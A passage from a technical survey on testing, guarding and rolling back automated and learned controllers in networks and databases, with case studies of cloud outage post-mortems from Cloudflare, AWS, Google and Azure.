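More data does not help if the new controller affects the control group. Let μ_T(p) be the average result for sessions with the new controller when it handles a share p of the traffic, and μ_C(p) the average for the other sessions. An ordinary trial measures:

μ_T(p) − μ_C(p)

The operator wants to know what would happen if all the traffic switched:

μ_T(1) − μ_C(0)

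The two are equal if the groups do not affect each other. On a congested link they do, because any capacity one group gains is taken from the other. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) showed this with ten senders on one link.

| Change | What a trial suggests | What happens if everyone switches |
|---|---|---|
| Each application opens two connections instead of one | Throughput doubles, with no more retransmissions | Throughput stays the same and the share of data sent again triples |
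| Senders space out their packets | Throughput halves, with no fewer retransmissions | Throughput stays the same and retransmissions fall sharply |
| BBR replaces Cubic for a tenth of connections | Throughput rises sharply | Throughput stays the same |
| Cubic replaces BBR for a tenth of connections | Throughput rises sharply | Throughput stays the same |

An operator who relied on such trials could switch from Cubic to BBR and back, and see a large improvement each time. The same error would favor a greedy learned controller. In tests by Mazilu and colleagues, Sage took up to a hundred times as much throughput as competing Cubic senders, so it might look excellent in a small trial.

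An experiment at Netflix then tested this on two very similar links to the same internet provider, both congested every evening. It capped video bitrates, which does not involve a learned model but affects congestion in the same way. The cap applied to 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other for five days, across about 14 million sessions in all. Within each link, capped sessions had about 5% lower throughput than uncapped ones, so an ordinary trial would have concluded that the cap did harm. Comparing the two links showed that the cap had raised throughput by 12% and reduced the minimum round-trip time by 24%, whereas the trials within each link had indicated that round-trip time increased by 5% and 12%. The within-link results were misleading because the cap relieved congestion for everyone on the link, including the control group.

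Such pairs of links are very rare. Only these two of Netflix's thousands of links were suitable, so Spang and colleagues recommend a *switchback* trial for other networks. Engineers pick a network whose traffic is fairly isolated and switch nearly all of it between the old and new controllers on randomly chosen days. A simulated switchback using the Netflix data gave results close to those of the full experiment. A simple comparison of the days before and after a change was less accurate, partly because weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic. Each switchback period must be long enough for the effects of the previous controller to fade, and it counts as only one data point.

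Even a switchback experiment measures only the operator's own traffic. If a controller takes capacity from other companies' users on the same link, the operator's data may show only an improvement.

### PCC Vivace in commercial services

Cohen, Gloukhenki and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild*, give a detailed account of an adaptive congestion controller in production. They are affiliated with Compira Labs, whose system it is, so they have a commercial interest in the results. The system uses PCC Vivace, which tries small changes to the sending rate and keeps those that improve this score:

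u(x) = αx^δ − βxL − γx × (dRTT/dt)

Here x is the sending rate, L is the loss rate, and dRTT/dt is how quickly the round-trip time is rising. The other symbols are settings; a higher β, for example, makes the sender react more strongly to loss. Every 10 to 20 minutes, a program in the cloud tries slightly different settings for each group of destinations and moves towards those that give better service.

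The research version of Vivace behaved erratically on real networks. It took too long to test each change of rate, and short bursts of traffic gave it too little data to judge the result. The engineers made it decide three to five times faster, and told it to ignore measurements based on too few packets. It may also cut its rate before a test is complete, but it may not raise it early. They added several safeguards:

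- Emergency brakes cut the rate sharply if loss exceeds a limit such as 10%, delay becomes excessive, or much less data arrives than the sender transmits.
- The cloud program can choose settings only from a permitted range. For instance, the penalty for loss has a minimum, which protects other senders.
- If results stay below average, or loss and delay are unusually high, the system returns to a safe configuration that has worked acceptably in many networks.
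- If the cloud program fails, each server continues with its last settings.

The last safeguard could leave a server with settings that no longer suit the network, and returning to a safe configuration appears to depend on the cloud program. The emergency brakes would still work because they run on the server itself.

| Service | Compared with | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok videos, Southeast Asia | BBR | 4 weeks, over 20 servers with the new system | Higher throughput and slightly lower delay |
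| Television, two Latin American countries | Cubic | A month, one server per group in each country | Share of time stalled down 24% and 29% |
| Game downloads, North America | BBR | 3 weeks, one server per group | Median download time down by over 50% |
| Video on demand, Middle East | BBR | A month, six servers per group | Share of time stalled down 32% |
| Uploads from a moving car, Asia | Cubic or BBR (the paper names both) | Five 30-minute drives | Median round trip down from 228 to 70 milliseconds, median throughput down 32% |

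The gains are large and appear in very different services, so they are probably not all due to chance. Their exact size is less certain because each group had only one server, and a difference between the two machines could account for part of a result. The groups also ran side by side at the same sites, so they may have shared congested links, and Vivace may have taken some of its extra throughput from the control group.

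The TikTok deployment offers some evidence against this. The delivery company's quality score kept improving as it moved all its traffic to the new system, which left no control group to lose capacity. But the score was relative to other delivery companies, so it would also have risen if their traffic had become slower.

Choosing what to optimise was also difficult, because TikTok supplied its quality scores only once a day and the system changes its settings every 20 minutes. The engineers instead optimised a combination of throughput and delay that had correlated with the scores in the past. An operator who uses such a proxy has to keep comparing it with the real scores.

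Alibaba has taken a more cautious approach in its content delivery network, where a model only picks among established congestion-control methods. If the model chooses badly, a connection still runs a method that engineers know well. *Learning Production-Optimized Congestion Control Selection for Alibaba Cloud CDN* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model improved users' quality of experience in over a year of use.

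### Widening the release and reversing it

After a successful trial, engineers usually raise p, the new controller's share of traffic, step by step and stop if service gets worse. Spang and colleagues point out that each step is also a new trial with a different p, so engineers can use the rollout to look for interference. To do this, they need to compare the control group's results with its results from before the release, as well as with the new controller's.

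Suppose average throughput was 50 megabits per second before the release. When 10% of sessions use the new controller, those sessions average 55 and the rest average 49.4. Comparing the two groups shows an 11% gain, but the average over all sessions is still 50, so the new controller has only taken capacity from the other sessions. Throughput in the control group has dropped by about 1% since before the release. Detecting that drop takes roughly half a million sessions per group if the standard deviation is twice the mean, so a canary with a few thousand sessions would show the gain but not the drop.

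Stopping at the first bad result can also lead engineers to reject a useful controller. A controller that spaces out its packets would look worse than its competitors at every small share of traffic, and engineers would probably abandon it before its benefits appeared. If they expect a controller to interfere unusually little with other traffic, they should test it with a switchback before rejecting it.

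The thresholds for automatically reversing a release need to match the amount of data. A program that checks the canary every hour and reverses the release whenever a difference passes the usual 5% test has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in a day, if each check uses independent data. Lowering the threshold for each check to 0.2% reduces this chance to about 5%, but the program then needs more data to detect real harm. An operator can combine a rule that reverses the release within the hour if results are 50% worse with another that looks for slight harm over several weeks.

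The second rule works only if some sessions keep using the old controller. An operator might leave 5% of traffic on it after the release, which also shows that the old controller still runs and could take over again.

Staging also depends on having many similar sessions to divide between controllers. A company with one large database cannot give a new index to 1% of it, so it has to test changes on a copy, or apply them to the live system and be ready to reverse them. Staging protects only against faults in changes that go through it, and several major outages came from changes that did not.

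## Trying and reversing changes in a live database

Engineers can test a change on a live database by making it, measuring the effect and reversing it if necessary. This works well because a bad index or plan usually costs only time and leaves the answers correct. There are four main exceptions:

- **Locks.** A transaction that changes rows locks them until it ends. If a bad plan makes it take ten minutes instead of a second, every other transaction that needs to change those rows has to wait.
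- **Full disks.** Indexes take up storage, and a bad plan can write huge temporary files. Once the disk is full, the database can't accept new data.
- **Memory.** Settings that allow the database more memory than the machine has can make it hang.
- **Durability.** A database normally saves a transaction to disk before confirming it. Some settings let it confirm first, which is faster, but a crash can then destroy transactions that users believe are complete. Changing the setting back does not recover them.

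If a tuner measures only speed, weaker durability registers as an improvement, so engineers need to keep settings that weaken durability out of the action envelope.

### Stopping a slow query and running it again

Suppose a database runs 1,000 queries that take 10 milliseconds each. A learned optimizer then chooses new plans for all of them. With the new plans, 950 queries become 20% faster, 45 stay the same and 5 become 50 times slower. The table shows the total time in milliseconds, with and without a rule that stops any query after 20 milliseconds and reruns it with the old plan.

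| Queries | Old plans | New plans | New plans with a 20 ms limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 that become faster | 9,500 | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| 45 that stay the same | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| 5 that become slower | 50 | 2,500 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,550 | 8,200 |

Without the limit, five bad plans cancel out the gains from 950 good ones. Common measures would not show this. The median falls from 10 to 8 milliseconds, and the 99th percentile stays at 10 because only 0.5% of the queries are slow.

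With the limit, each bad plan takes 30 milliseconds, 20 for the failed attempt and 10 for the rerun. If the database also records which five queries failed and uses their old plans from then on, the total falls to 8,100 milliseconds.

The limit works like the break-even rule for an idle server. If the limit equals the old running time, no query takes more than twice as long as before. But running times vary, so a limit of exactly 10 milliseconds would stop many queries that were about to finish. The limit here is twice the old time, so a query can take up to three times as long as before.

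Some queries can't simply run again. If a query has changed data, the database has to undo the changes first, which may take as long as making them did. It can't undo effects outside the database, such as a sent email. An application may also have acted on the first rows before the rest arrived. Time limits are hard to set for new queries because there are no earlier running times to base them on. If a report that normally takes two hours has a four-hour limit, an attempt that reaches the limit and a rerun take six hours in total, which may be too late.

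Reruns are also risky when the whole database is overloaded. Every query then runs slowly, whatever its plan, and each rerun adds more work. Retries kept the queue full in this way in Alvaro and colleagues' simulation. An operator can prevent this by capping the share of queries that may run twice and returning all queries to their old plans when reruns reach the cap.

### Building an index and testing it

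Microsoft's cloud database, Azure SQL Database, can manage indexes automatically. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues) describes the indexing service after it had been generally available for more than two years.

An index tuner typically has the query optimizer estimate how much work each query would take if a proposed index existed. These predictions depend on estimated row counts, which are often badly wrong, so Azure also tests the index after building it. Brent Ozar's *Performance Tuning* (2019) shows the script that builds the index. The script first checks whether automatic indexing is still switched on. It also gives the build a low deadlock priority, so if the build and a customer's query each hold a lock that the other needs, the database cancels the build.

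The service then compares the processor time that queries used before and after the change, according to *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018). Processor time is a steadier measure than total running time because it leaves out time spent waiting for other queries. The test can last up to three days, since some queries run rarely. If performance has worsened, the service drops the index. Microsoft says the service also reverses changes that bring no improvement. An unhelpful index would otherwise keep taking up storage and slowing writes.

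The test covers only indexes that the service builds itself, including those a customer approves through Azure's website. A customer who copies the recommendation and runs it by hand gets no test and no automatic reversal.

Azure removed about 11% of the indexes it created because they made queries much slower, according to *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025). To find out why, the Microsoft researchers ran 724 queries from four benchmarks and ten real workloads with different sets of indexes. They counted a regression whenever a query took at least 50% longer than before.

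| How they added indexes | Comparisons | Regressions | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recommended indexes for a query at once | 724 | 6.4% | Fell from 5.4 to 2.9 hours |
| One index at a time | 988 | 10.2% | Rose from 11.1 to 15.1 hours |
| Different subsets of the recommended indexes | 1.17 million | 7.4% | Fell from 7,277 to 4,559 hours |

The share of regressions is a poor measure of their severity. When the researchers added one index at a time, a single customer's workload rose from 8.7 to 13.3 hours, accounting for the entire net increase. The other 13 workloads together fell from 2.4 to 1.8 hours.

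Most of the serious regressions came from *nested-loop joins*, in which the database takes each row from one table and looks up the matching rows in another. An index makes each lookup fast, so this method works very well for a few rows, but it is very slow for millions. In one query, the optimizer estimated 52,900 rows when there were 4.4 million. It had estimated that the new index would reduce the work in this part of the plan by about 8%, but the time rose from 1.9 to 5.4 seconds.

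The same query shows that a reversal has to be complete. SQL Server also collects new statistics about the data when it creates an index, and these can change the optimizer's row estimates. When the researchers kept the new statistics but left out the index, the query became even slower, so dropping only the index would have made things worse.

Wu and colleagues built a detector that looks for expensive nested-loop joins before anyone builds the index. It uses the actual row counts from the old plan to correct the optimizer's estimates for the new one. In their tests, it did much better than machine-learning detectors. They also suggest that after a regression, the database could keep the recommended indexes and stop the optimizer from using the harmful one for the affected query. This is a narrower reversal than the simplest response, which is to remove all the recommended indexes.

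This would not help if the harm came from writes, because the database has to update an index whichever plans it uses. Virtual-DBA, a consultancy, investigated an index that Azure had removed. The affected operations had used 108% more resources with the index, and the whole workload 3.9% more, because the database had to update the index during frequent bulk inserts. Azure's reports did not identify the operation responsible, so the consultants had to find it in the database's query history.

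Automatic indexing in Oracle's database first builds an index as *invisible*, which hides it from ordinary queries, and tests it on recorded ones. It makes the index visible if performance improves, and can prevent individual queries that become slower from using it. Live queries are protected from bad plans during the test, but the index can still slow writes because the database has to keep it up to date even while it is invisible.

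### Steering the query optimizer

Changing a query's plan is easier to reverse than changing an index, because it directly affects only that query, while an index can affect every query on a table. *Bao* (2020) presents a learned system that uses a list of hint sets to guide the existing optimizer. One hint, for example, tells the optimizer not to use nested-loop joins. The optimizer produces a plan for each set, a neural network predicts how each plan will perform, and Bao runs the plan with the best predicted performance.

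If Bao always used the network's current best guess, it would leave promising options untested. It therefore uses *Thompson sampling*, which picks at random one of the many versions of the network that could fit the results so far. Their predictions differ where there is little evidence, so Bao sometimes tries an uncertain option. Every plan on the menu is valid, but some may still be extremely slow, so Bao needs another guard if it runs these trials on live queries.

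Microsoft adapted this method to SCOPE, its internal system for processing very large datasets. Bao considered 48 sets of hints, but SCOPE's optimizer has 256 rules, which would allow 2^256 combinations if each could be on or off. The first version recompiled each job with 1,000 random combinations, test-ran the ten with the lowest estimated costs and kept the fastest. *Steering Query Optimizers* evaluated this version on workloads with 150,000 jobs a day, and some jobs finished up to 90% sooner.

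The tests were expensive, and nobody could explain why a particular combination had helped or harmed a job. Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft*, therefore changed only one rule per job. Their system, QO-Advisor, runs these steps every day:

1. A learned model suggests at most one rule to switch on or off for each job that runs regularly.
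2. The optimizer recompiles the job with this change. QO-Advisor discards the suggestion if compilation fails or the estimated cost rises.
3. QO-Advisor runs a small number of the remaining jobs outside production, with and without the change.
4. A second model uses the results to predict whether the change would really help, because a single test run on a busy cluster is unreliable.
5. The optimizer applies the approved changes the next time each job runs.

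The first model learns from estimated costs instead of actual running times. Estimates are less accurate, but SCOPE runs hundreds of thousands of jobs a day, and testing even a small fraction of them would take too many computing resources. An untested plan could also take orders of magnitude longer than the old one. The later steps catch some cases where a job with a lower estimated cost does not run faster.

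If a job becomes slower anyway, engineers know which rule to change back. By 2022, Microsoft had enabled QO-Advisor by default in SCOPE, though only for recurring jobs, which make up just over 60% of all jobs. But *HERO* (2024) argues that changing one hint at a time limits the possible gains. In one of its examples, hints about how to join or read tables help only if the database also changes how many processors work on the query in parallel.

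SQL Server can also reverse a bad plan automatically, whether or not a model chose it. According to Microsoft's *Describe automatic tuning*, the database returns to the last good plan if this should save more than 10 seconds of processor time, or if the new plan causes more errors. It switches back after 15 runs of the query, so users experience the bad plan several times first. The database keeps monitoring the old plan and stops forcing it if it performs no better than the new one.

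### Predicting the running time before execution

A guard could avoid the failed runs if it knew in advance how long a plan might take. Liu, Giridhara and Sabek (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Verifiable Learned Query Optimization*, calculate such a limit from a model's past errors. They run a set of test plans, record how far each actual time t was from the model's prediction c, and find an error bound C such that:

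P(|t − c| ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding the bound. C is the error at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, when the errors from K test plans are sorted from smallest to largest. With 99 plans and δ = 10%, C is the 90th smallest error.

Suppose that error is 120 milliseconds and the model predicts 180 milliseconds for a new plan. The actual time will be at most 300 milliseconds with a probability of at least 90%. If the operator's limit is 250 milliseconds, the database can discard the plan and use its traditional optimizer instead. Some learned optimizers build a plan step by step, and the check can run on their unfinished plans. The method needs at least 9 test plans for 90% confidence and 99 for 99%.

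In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used this check to replace the plans for seven queries, which saved 12 seconds in total. But the check only shows that the learned plan is risky, so the traditional optimizer's plan may also be slow.

The guarantee holds on average over all plans, not separately for each kind of plan. In the earlier example, 5 of the 1,000 queries became 50 times slower. A 99% guarantee allows about 10 plans in every 1,000 to exceed their bounds, so it could hold even if the plans for all five queries exceeded theirs. It also doesn't limit how far a plan can exceed its bound. A database therefore still needs a time limit during execution.

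The calculation also assumes that new queries resemble the test queries. If the workload changes, errors on the old queries may be a poor predictor of errors on new ones. Liu and colleagues offer a version that adjusts the bound for the change, but an operator first has to estimate how large the change is.

### Tuning settings without falling below the default

Configuration settings are riskier to test because they affect every query at once. In *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022) ran two existing tuning programs on a MySQL database. Both found good settings in the end, but 50–70% of the settings they tried were worse than the default. They also made the database hang twice by allocating more memory than the machine had.

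The researchers' own system, OnlineTune, tunes a live database and tries to keep every trial at least as good as the default. Every three minutes, it measures the current mix of queries and the data they use, then chooses settings for the next three minutes. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the performance of each candidate, μ, and the uncertainty of that prediction, σ. OnlineTune considers a candidate safe only if:

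μ − βσ > τ

Here τ is the performance of the default settings, and β determines how cautious the system is. In this hypothetical example, the default handles 1,000 transactions per second and β is 2.

| Candidate | Prediction (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Cautious estimate (μ − βσ) | Safe to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100 | 30 | 1,040 | Yes |
| B | 1,300 | 200 | 900 | No |
| B, after trials of similar settings | 1,250 | 100 | 1,050 | Yes |

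B looks better than A from the start, but OnlineTune can't try B until safer trials have reduced the uncertainty. It usually picks the safe candidate with the highest optimistic estimate, μ + βσ. Occasionally it picks a very uncertain one at the edge of the safe group to find out whether the group can grow.

OnlineTune also searches only near the best settings found so far. At first it may change each setting by about 5% of its range. It doubles this limit after a series of improvements and halves it after a series of failures.

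Hand-written rules exclude some settings that the statistical model would misjudge. The model assumes that similar values have similar effects, but in MySQL a thread limit of 0 means no limit, while a limit of 1 allows only one thread at a time. A tuner that starts at 0 may therefore try 1 as if it were a small, harmless change. If a rule repeatedly blocks the setting that the model selects, OnlineTune can test that setting and relax the rule if nothing goes wrong. This is unsafe for rules that prevent hangs or data loss, because one trial could do the damage.

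In tests with changing workloads, each with 400 three-minute trials, OnlineTune caused no system failures. Existing tuners used unsafe settings in 22–98% of their trials, and OnlineTune tried 91.0–99.5% fewer unsafe settings than these tuners. It also performed 16–22% better than settings chosen by experienced administrators. In another test, on recorded traffic from a real application, it tried several unsafe settings early on, but all of them performed within 10% of the default.

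Safety checks can slow down the search. On a steady workload of business transactions, OnlineTune needed 176 trials, almost nine hours, to get within 10% of the best known result, while an ordinary tuner without the safety check needed 74. But on a workload modelled on Twitter, OnlineTune was faster, needing 129 trials to the ordinary tuner's 158.

### Tuning one query at a time

*Rockhopper* (Kroth, Matusevych and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's tuner for Apache Spark, a system that processes large datasets on many machines. The tuner limits the risk by changing only three settings, such as the number of pieces into which Spark divides data when it joins tables, and by trying values close to a baseline. It tunes each query separately and gradually moves the baseline towards the values that work better. The paper reports a performance gain of about 20% on customers' workloads since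 the tuner's release in June 2024.

Microsoft offers the feature, under the name autotune, as a preview that is off by default. It works on only one version of the company's Spark service and does not support later ones. Even when a customer has turned it on, it skips some queries:

- Queries that take less than 15 seconds, which are too short to tune effectively.
- Queries that don't match the supported read-only patterns.
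- Runs that process an unusually large amount of data, because their times would say little about the settings.

Autotune often needs 20 to 25 runs to find good settings. Tuning a query that runs once a day would therefore take about three weeks, and tuning one that runs once a month would take about two years.

### Noisy measurements

Cloud machines vary in speed, so a setting's good test result may be partly luck. *TUNA* (2025) found that 5% measurement noise makes a tuner take 2.5 times as long to find the best settings.

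Luck matters more when a tuner compares many candidates. Suppose 100 candidates all perform exactly as well as the default, and the tuner measures each once with 5% noise. On average, the best of them will appear about 12.5% better than the default, but that gain will disappear if the tuner adopts it. Testing the winner again and using only the new measurements avoids this overestimate.

TUNA deals with noise by discarding settings whose results are unstable and correcting the other measurements. On a PostgreSQL database running a real company's workload, the settings it found gave average running times 1.88 times lower than those from ordinary tuning, and the times varied much less.

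Longer trials also reduce noise, but they leave a bad setting in place for longer. Zhang, Tan and colleagues found that OnlineTune performed worse with five-second trials than with one-minute trials, and more of the settings it tried were unsafe.

### Changes that stop working

A change can pass its test and become harmful later. Zhang, Tan and colleagues took the best settings from the two existing tuners and applied them to a workload whose mix of transactions gradually changed. The settings beat the default at first but were worse than it after 75 minutes. Similarly, an index that passes a three-day test in the middle of the month may still slow down the accounting jobs that run on the last day.

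The database therefore has to keep measuring after it accepts a change. This is harder than the original test because the old settings are no longer in use. If queries become slower, the cause may be the tuned settings or a growing amount of data, and the old settings might be slower still. OnlineTune assumes the operator can measure or predict the default's performance for any workload. If the prediction is too low, OnlineTune will accept settings that are worse than the default.

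An operator can check whether tuning helps by returning to the default for short, randomly chosen periods, as in a switchback trial. Any benefit of tuning is lost during those periods. The method works better for settings than for indexes, which may take hours to rebuild.

### Slow reversals

The harm from a bad change depends on how long it lasts. Microsoft once needed about 12 hours to detect and reverse a harmful index change in Azure, and later cut this to an hour or less.

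Dropping an index is usually quick, but the database needs a brief lock on the table. It may have to wait for a long query to finish before it gets the lock, and new queries can queue up behind it. Restoring a dropped index is much slower. At 50 megabytes per second, a 200-gigabyte index takes over an hour to write, and the work competes with customers' queries. Microsoft's *Automatic tuning* notes that Azure can also drop indexes that appear unused, so this delay matters there. In databases that support invisible indexes, engineers can hide an index for a few weeks before deleting it, and can make it visible again in moments.

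Some settings take effect only after a restart, so the tuner interrupts every user when it changes one and again when it reverses the change. Zhang, Tan and colleagues avoided restarts by tuning just 40 settings, all of which MySQL can change while running.

Performance may not recover immediately after a tuner reverses a change. If the tuner shrinks the memory that holds frequently used data, the database discards some of that data. Restoring the setting may take seconds, but queries stay slow until the database has read the data from disk again. Measurements from this period make the old setting look bad, and an automatic tuner that relies on them may change it again. The tuner should wait until the memory has refilled before it evaluates the restored setting.

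## Outages in which automation or its guards failed

After a major outage, cloud companies often publish a *post-mortem*, a report on what went wrong and what they will change. Most of the outages below did not involve machine learning, but guards are ordinary software, built from limits, health checks, off switches and stored settings, and post-mortems show how these parts fail under real load. Companies write these reports about themselves, so they choose what to leave out.

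### A limit without a fallback

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its learned models scores every request to help websites tell bots from human visitors. A file lists the model's input features. In 2025, a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each version straight to its whole network so that the model could keep up with attackers.

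On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the access permissions of a database used to build the feature file for the company's bot-detection model. The query that built the file did not specify which of two sets of tables to describe, so after the change it returned duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The software on the servers normally used about 60 features and had room for 200, but the new file contained more than 200. The code checked the limit but did not handle a file that exceeded it, so the program crashed, and websites returned errors for about three hours.

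The limit prevented an oversized file from using too much memory, as intended. But the servers had no fallback, even though the previous file had worked minutes earlier. Engineers ended the main outage by manually restoring an old file.

Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of this software at the time. The old version did not crash, but it fell back to a default score of zero for every request, so websites that used the scores to block bots also turned away many real visitors. Websites that did not use the scores were unaffected.

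The cause was hard to find because engineers were updating the database gradually. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only if it ran on an updated part, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack and took about two hours to focus on the file. If the servers had rejected the bad file and reported why, the search would probably have been much shorter.

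By spring 2026, Cloudflare had changed its servers to "fail stale", which means they keep the old file if they cannot read a new one. If there is no old file, the servers let traffic through without a score. Cloudflare also releases most configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if service gets worse. An old file becomes less useful as attackers change their methods, so an operator needs an alert when servers reject a new one.

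### A check that went out of date

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, did not involve a learned algorithm. It started in the software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that one can fail without stopping updates. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives this sequence:

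1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat the check.
4. The other Enactor started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the plan that was now in use, which left DynamoDB without any addresses.

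The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. AWS switched off both programs worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans.

A guard for a learned component can fail in the same way. Suppose a queue with a limit of 100 requests holds 75, so the guard permits a batch of 25. If the queue grows to 90 before the batch arrives, the batch will push it over the limit. The guard needs to check again immediately before the action, or combine the check and the action into a single step that nothing can interrupt.

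Engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses in under three hours, but the outage lasted more than 14. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and had to register them again. It had so many to register that registrations timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. Alvaro and colleagues' simulated server got stuck in the same way. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state, and almost two hours passed before engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines to clear the queues.

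New virtual machines then failed their health checks because they went into service before their network settings had arrived. Load balancers repeatedly removed working machines and brought them back, which overloaded the health-check system. Automatic failover then took more capacity out of service. The connection errors stopped after engineers turned automatic failover off. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove during automatic failover.

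AWS's support website also had a fallback, meant to bypass the system that holds account data if that system failed to respond. The system instead returned invalid data, so the fallback did not help and the website locked out legitimate customers. A fallback that starts only when a component fails to respond does not protect against wrong output, which is the more likely fault in a learned model.

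### A faulty policy in every region

On 12 June 2025, a faulty policy disrupted Google Cloud worldwide. This outage did not involve a learned algorithm either. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google Cloud customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's full report. A program called Service Control checks each request to Google Cloud against policies such as usage quotas. Two weeks before the outage, Google had released new code for Service Control region by region. The staged release revealed no fault because the new code ran only when someone added a certain kind of policy, and nobody added one during the release.

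The policy that finally triggered the code had blank fields. Google's databases copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region, then crashed again each time it restarted.

Google had included an off switch for the new code, and it worked. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished applying the switch within 40. In some large regions, however, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database holding the policies. The copies did not use *randomized exponential backoff*, in which each program waits a random time before retrying and the maximum wait grows after each failure. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

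Google's public status page depended on the systems that had failed, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost their own monitoring, which ran on Google Cloud.

Google decided to roll out policy data in stages, keep new features off by default and let requests through when a check fails. Letting requests through is reasonable for a quota check, where the risk is that a customer may briefly use too much, but it would be dangerous for a check on who may read private data.

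A canary rollout can only test code that runs during it. If a learned controller does well in its canary, its fallback may never run, so engineers have to trigger the fallback on purpose to test it.

### Off switches, clean-up tasks and filters

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that a mechanism meant to make a system more reliable can also bring it down. The outage came less than three weeks after Cloudflare's November one. Engineers were releasing a security fix in stages when they found that an internal testing tool could not handle it. They turned off the tool's rules with a killswitch, which takes effect across the network within seconds.

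Cloudflare had used this killswitch several times before, and its engineers followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever used it on a rule that starts another set of rules. The older version of Cloudflare's software skipped the rule correctly, then failed when it looked for the rule's results, because there were none. According to Cloudflare (2025), the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. The newer version did not have the bug, although in November it had crashed when the older one had not. Running two separately written versions therefore limited the damage both times.

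*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an outage caused by a change made under Cloudflare's own safety programme. Staff had been removing departing customers' blocks of internet addresses by hand, which was risky, so engineers wrote a task to do it automatically. The task was supposed to request only the blocks marked for deletion, but it left a value blank, so the server returned every block and the task began deleting them.

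An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. They were not all restored until about five hours after the first deletion, because for some of them the task had also deleted the settings that connected the addresses to Cloudflare's services. Tests had covered the steps a customer would take, but not a task that acted by itself. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker that stops unusually fast or broad changes. The task withdrew about 22 blocks a minute on average, so a limit of 50 an hour would have stopped it in under three minutes.

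Filters around AI models can fail too. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that serves all its Gemini models. Certain requests then caused the filter to lose capacity, and customers received overload errors for almost two hours, according to Google Cloud (2026). Engineers reversed the change and added capacity. Bypassing the filter might have restored service sooner but would have removed the protection. A filter that has to stay on needs as much spare capacity and as careful a release process as the models behind it.

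Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes a health check that prolonged an outage of the Azure OpenAI service in Sweden on 29 September 2026. A software deployment cleared stored data at a busy time, and requests to a back-end service rose to about 20 times normal. That service's machines ran out of network connections. Their health check required a connection to a database, so the overloaded machines failed it and restarted automatically, which left fewer machines to handle the load.

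The database was healthy, and adding machines and memory did not help. Service recovered within 20 minutes after engineers removed the database connection from the health check, but by then the outage had lasted more than five and a half hours. Restarting can fix a fault in a single machine, but it worsens an overload that the machines share.

### A bad configuration saved as the last good one

Rolling back to a saved version works only if that version is good. Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which delivers websites from more than 200 locations, releases customers' configuration changes in stages, with health checks at each one. It saves a configuration that passes every stage as the "last known good" version.

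*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) reports that this guard blocked a bad configuration in October 2025. Engineers cleaning up stuck data by hand then bypassed the guard, and on 9 October the configuration caused crashes, mainly in Europe and Africa. Microsoft has since changed its tools so that clean-up work must go through the same stages and checks as any other change.

A worse outage happened on 29 October, even though nobody had bypassed the guard. Another bad configuration passed every health check because it caused harm only later, when a background process cleaned up old data. It spread worldwide and replaced the saved good version before the servers began to crash. Each server then had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about 4.5 hours.

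Microsoft now makes servers finish this processing before they report success, so that a fault of this kind shows up within 10 seconds at each stage. It also added stages and longer waits between them, which increased the release time from 5–10 minutes to about 45 minutes. Tiwari and colleagues also describe Food Taster, a separate process on each server that loads every new configuration first and handles no customer traffic. If Food Taster crashes, the rest of the server keeps running.

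This problem is harder to solve for a learned component because the harm it does may take days or weeks to appear, as with an index that slows down only month-end accounting. Engineers therefore need to keep several earlier versions, including one that has run through a full workload cycle.

Saved configurations helped end an Azure outage on 30 September 2026. A surge of postponed updates had overwhelmed a service that supplies settings to Azure's network gateways. A health check marked restarted gateways as ready before they had their routes, so the update moved on to their backups, and some customers lost both gateways. After requests for settings had failed for about 30 minutes, the gateways used their local copies and reconnected. A shorter wait would have shortened the outage, but gateways would also have used old routes more often.

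### A backup with the same blind spot

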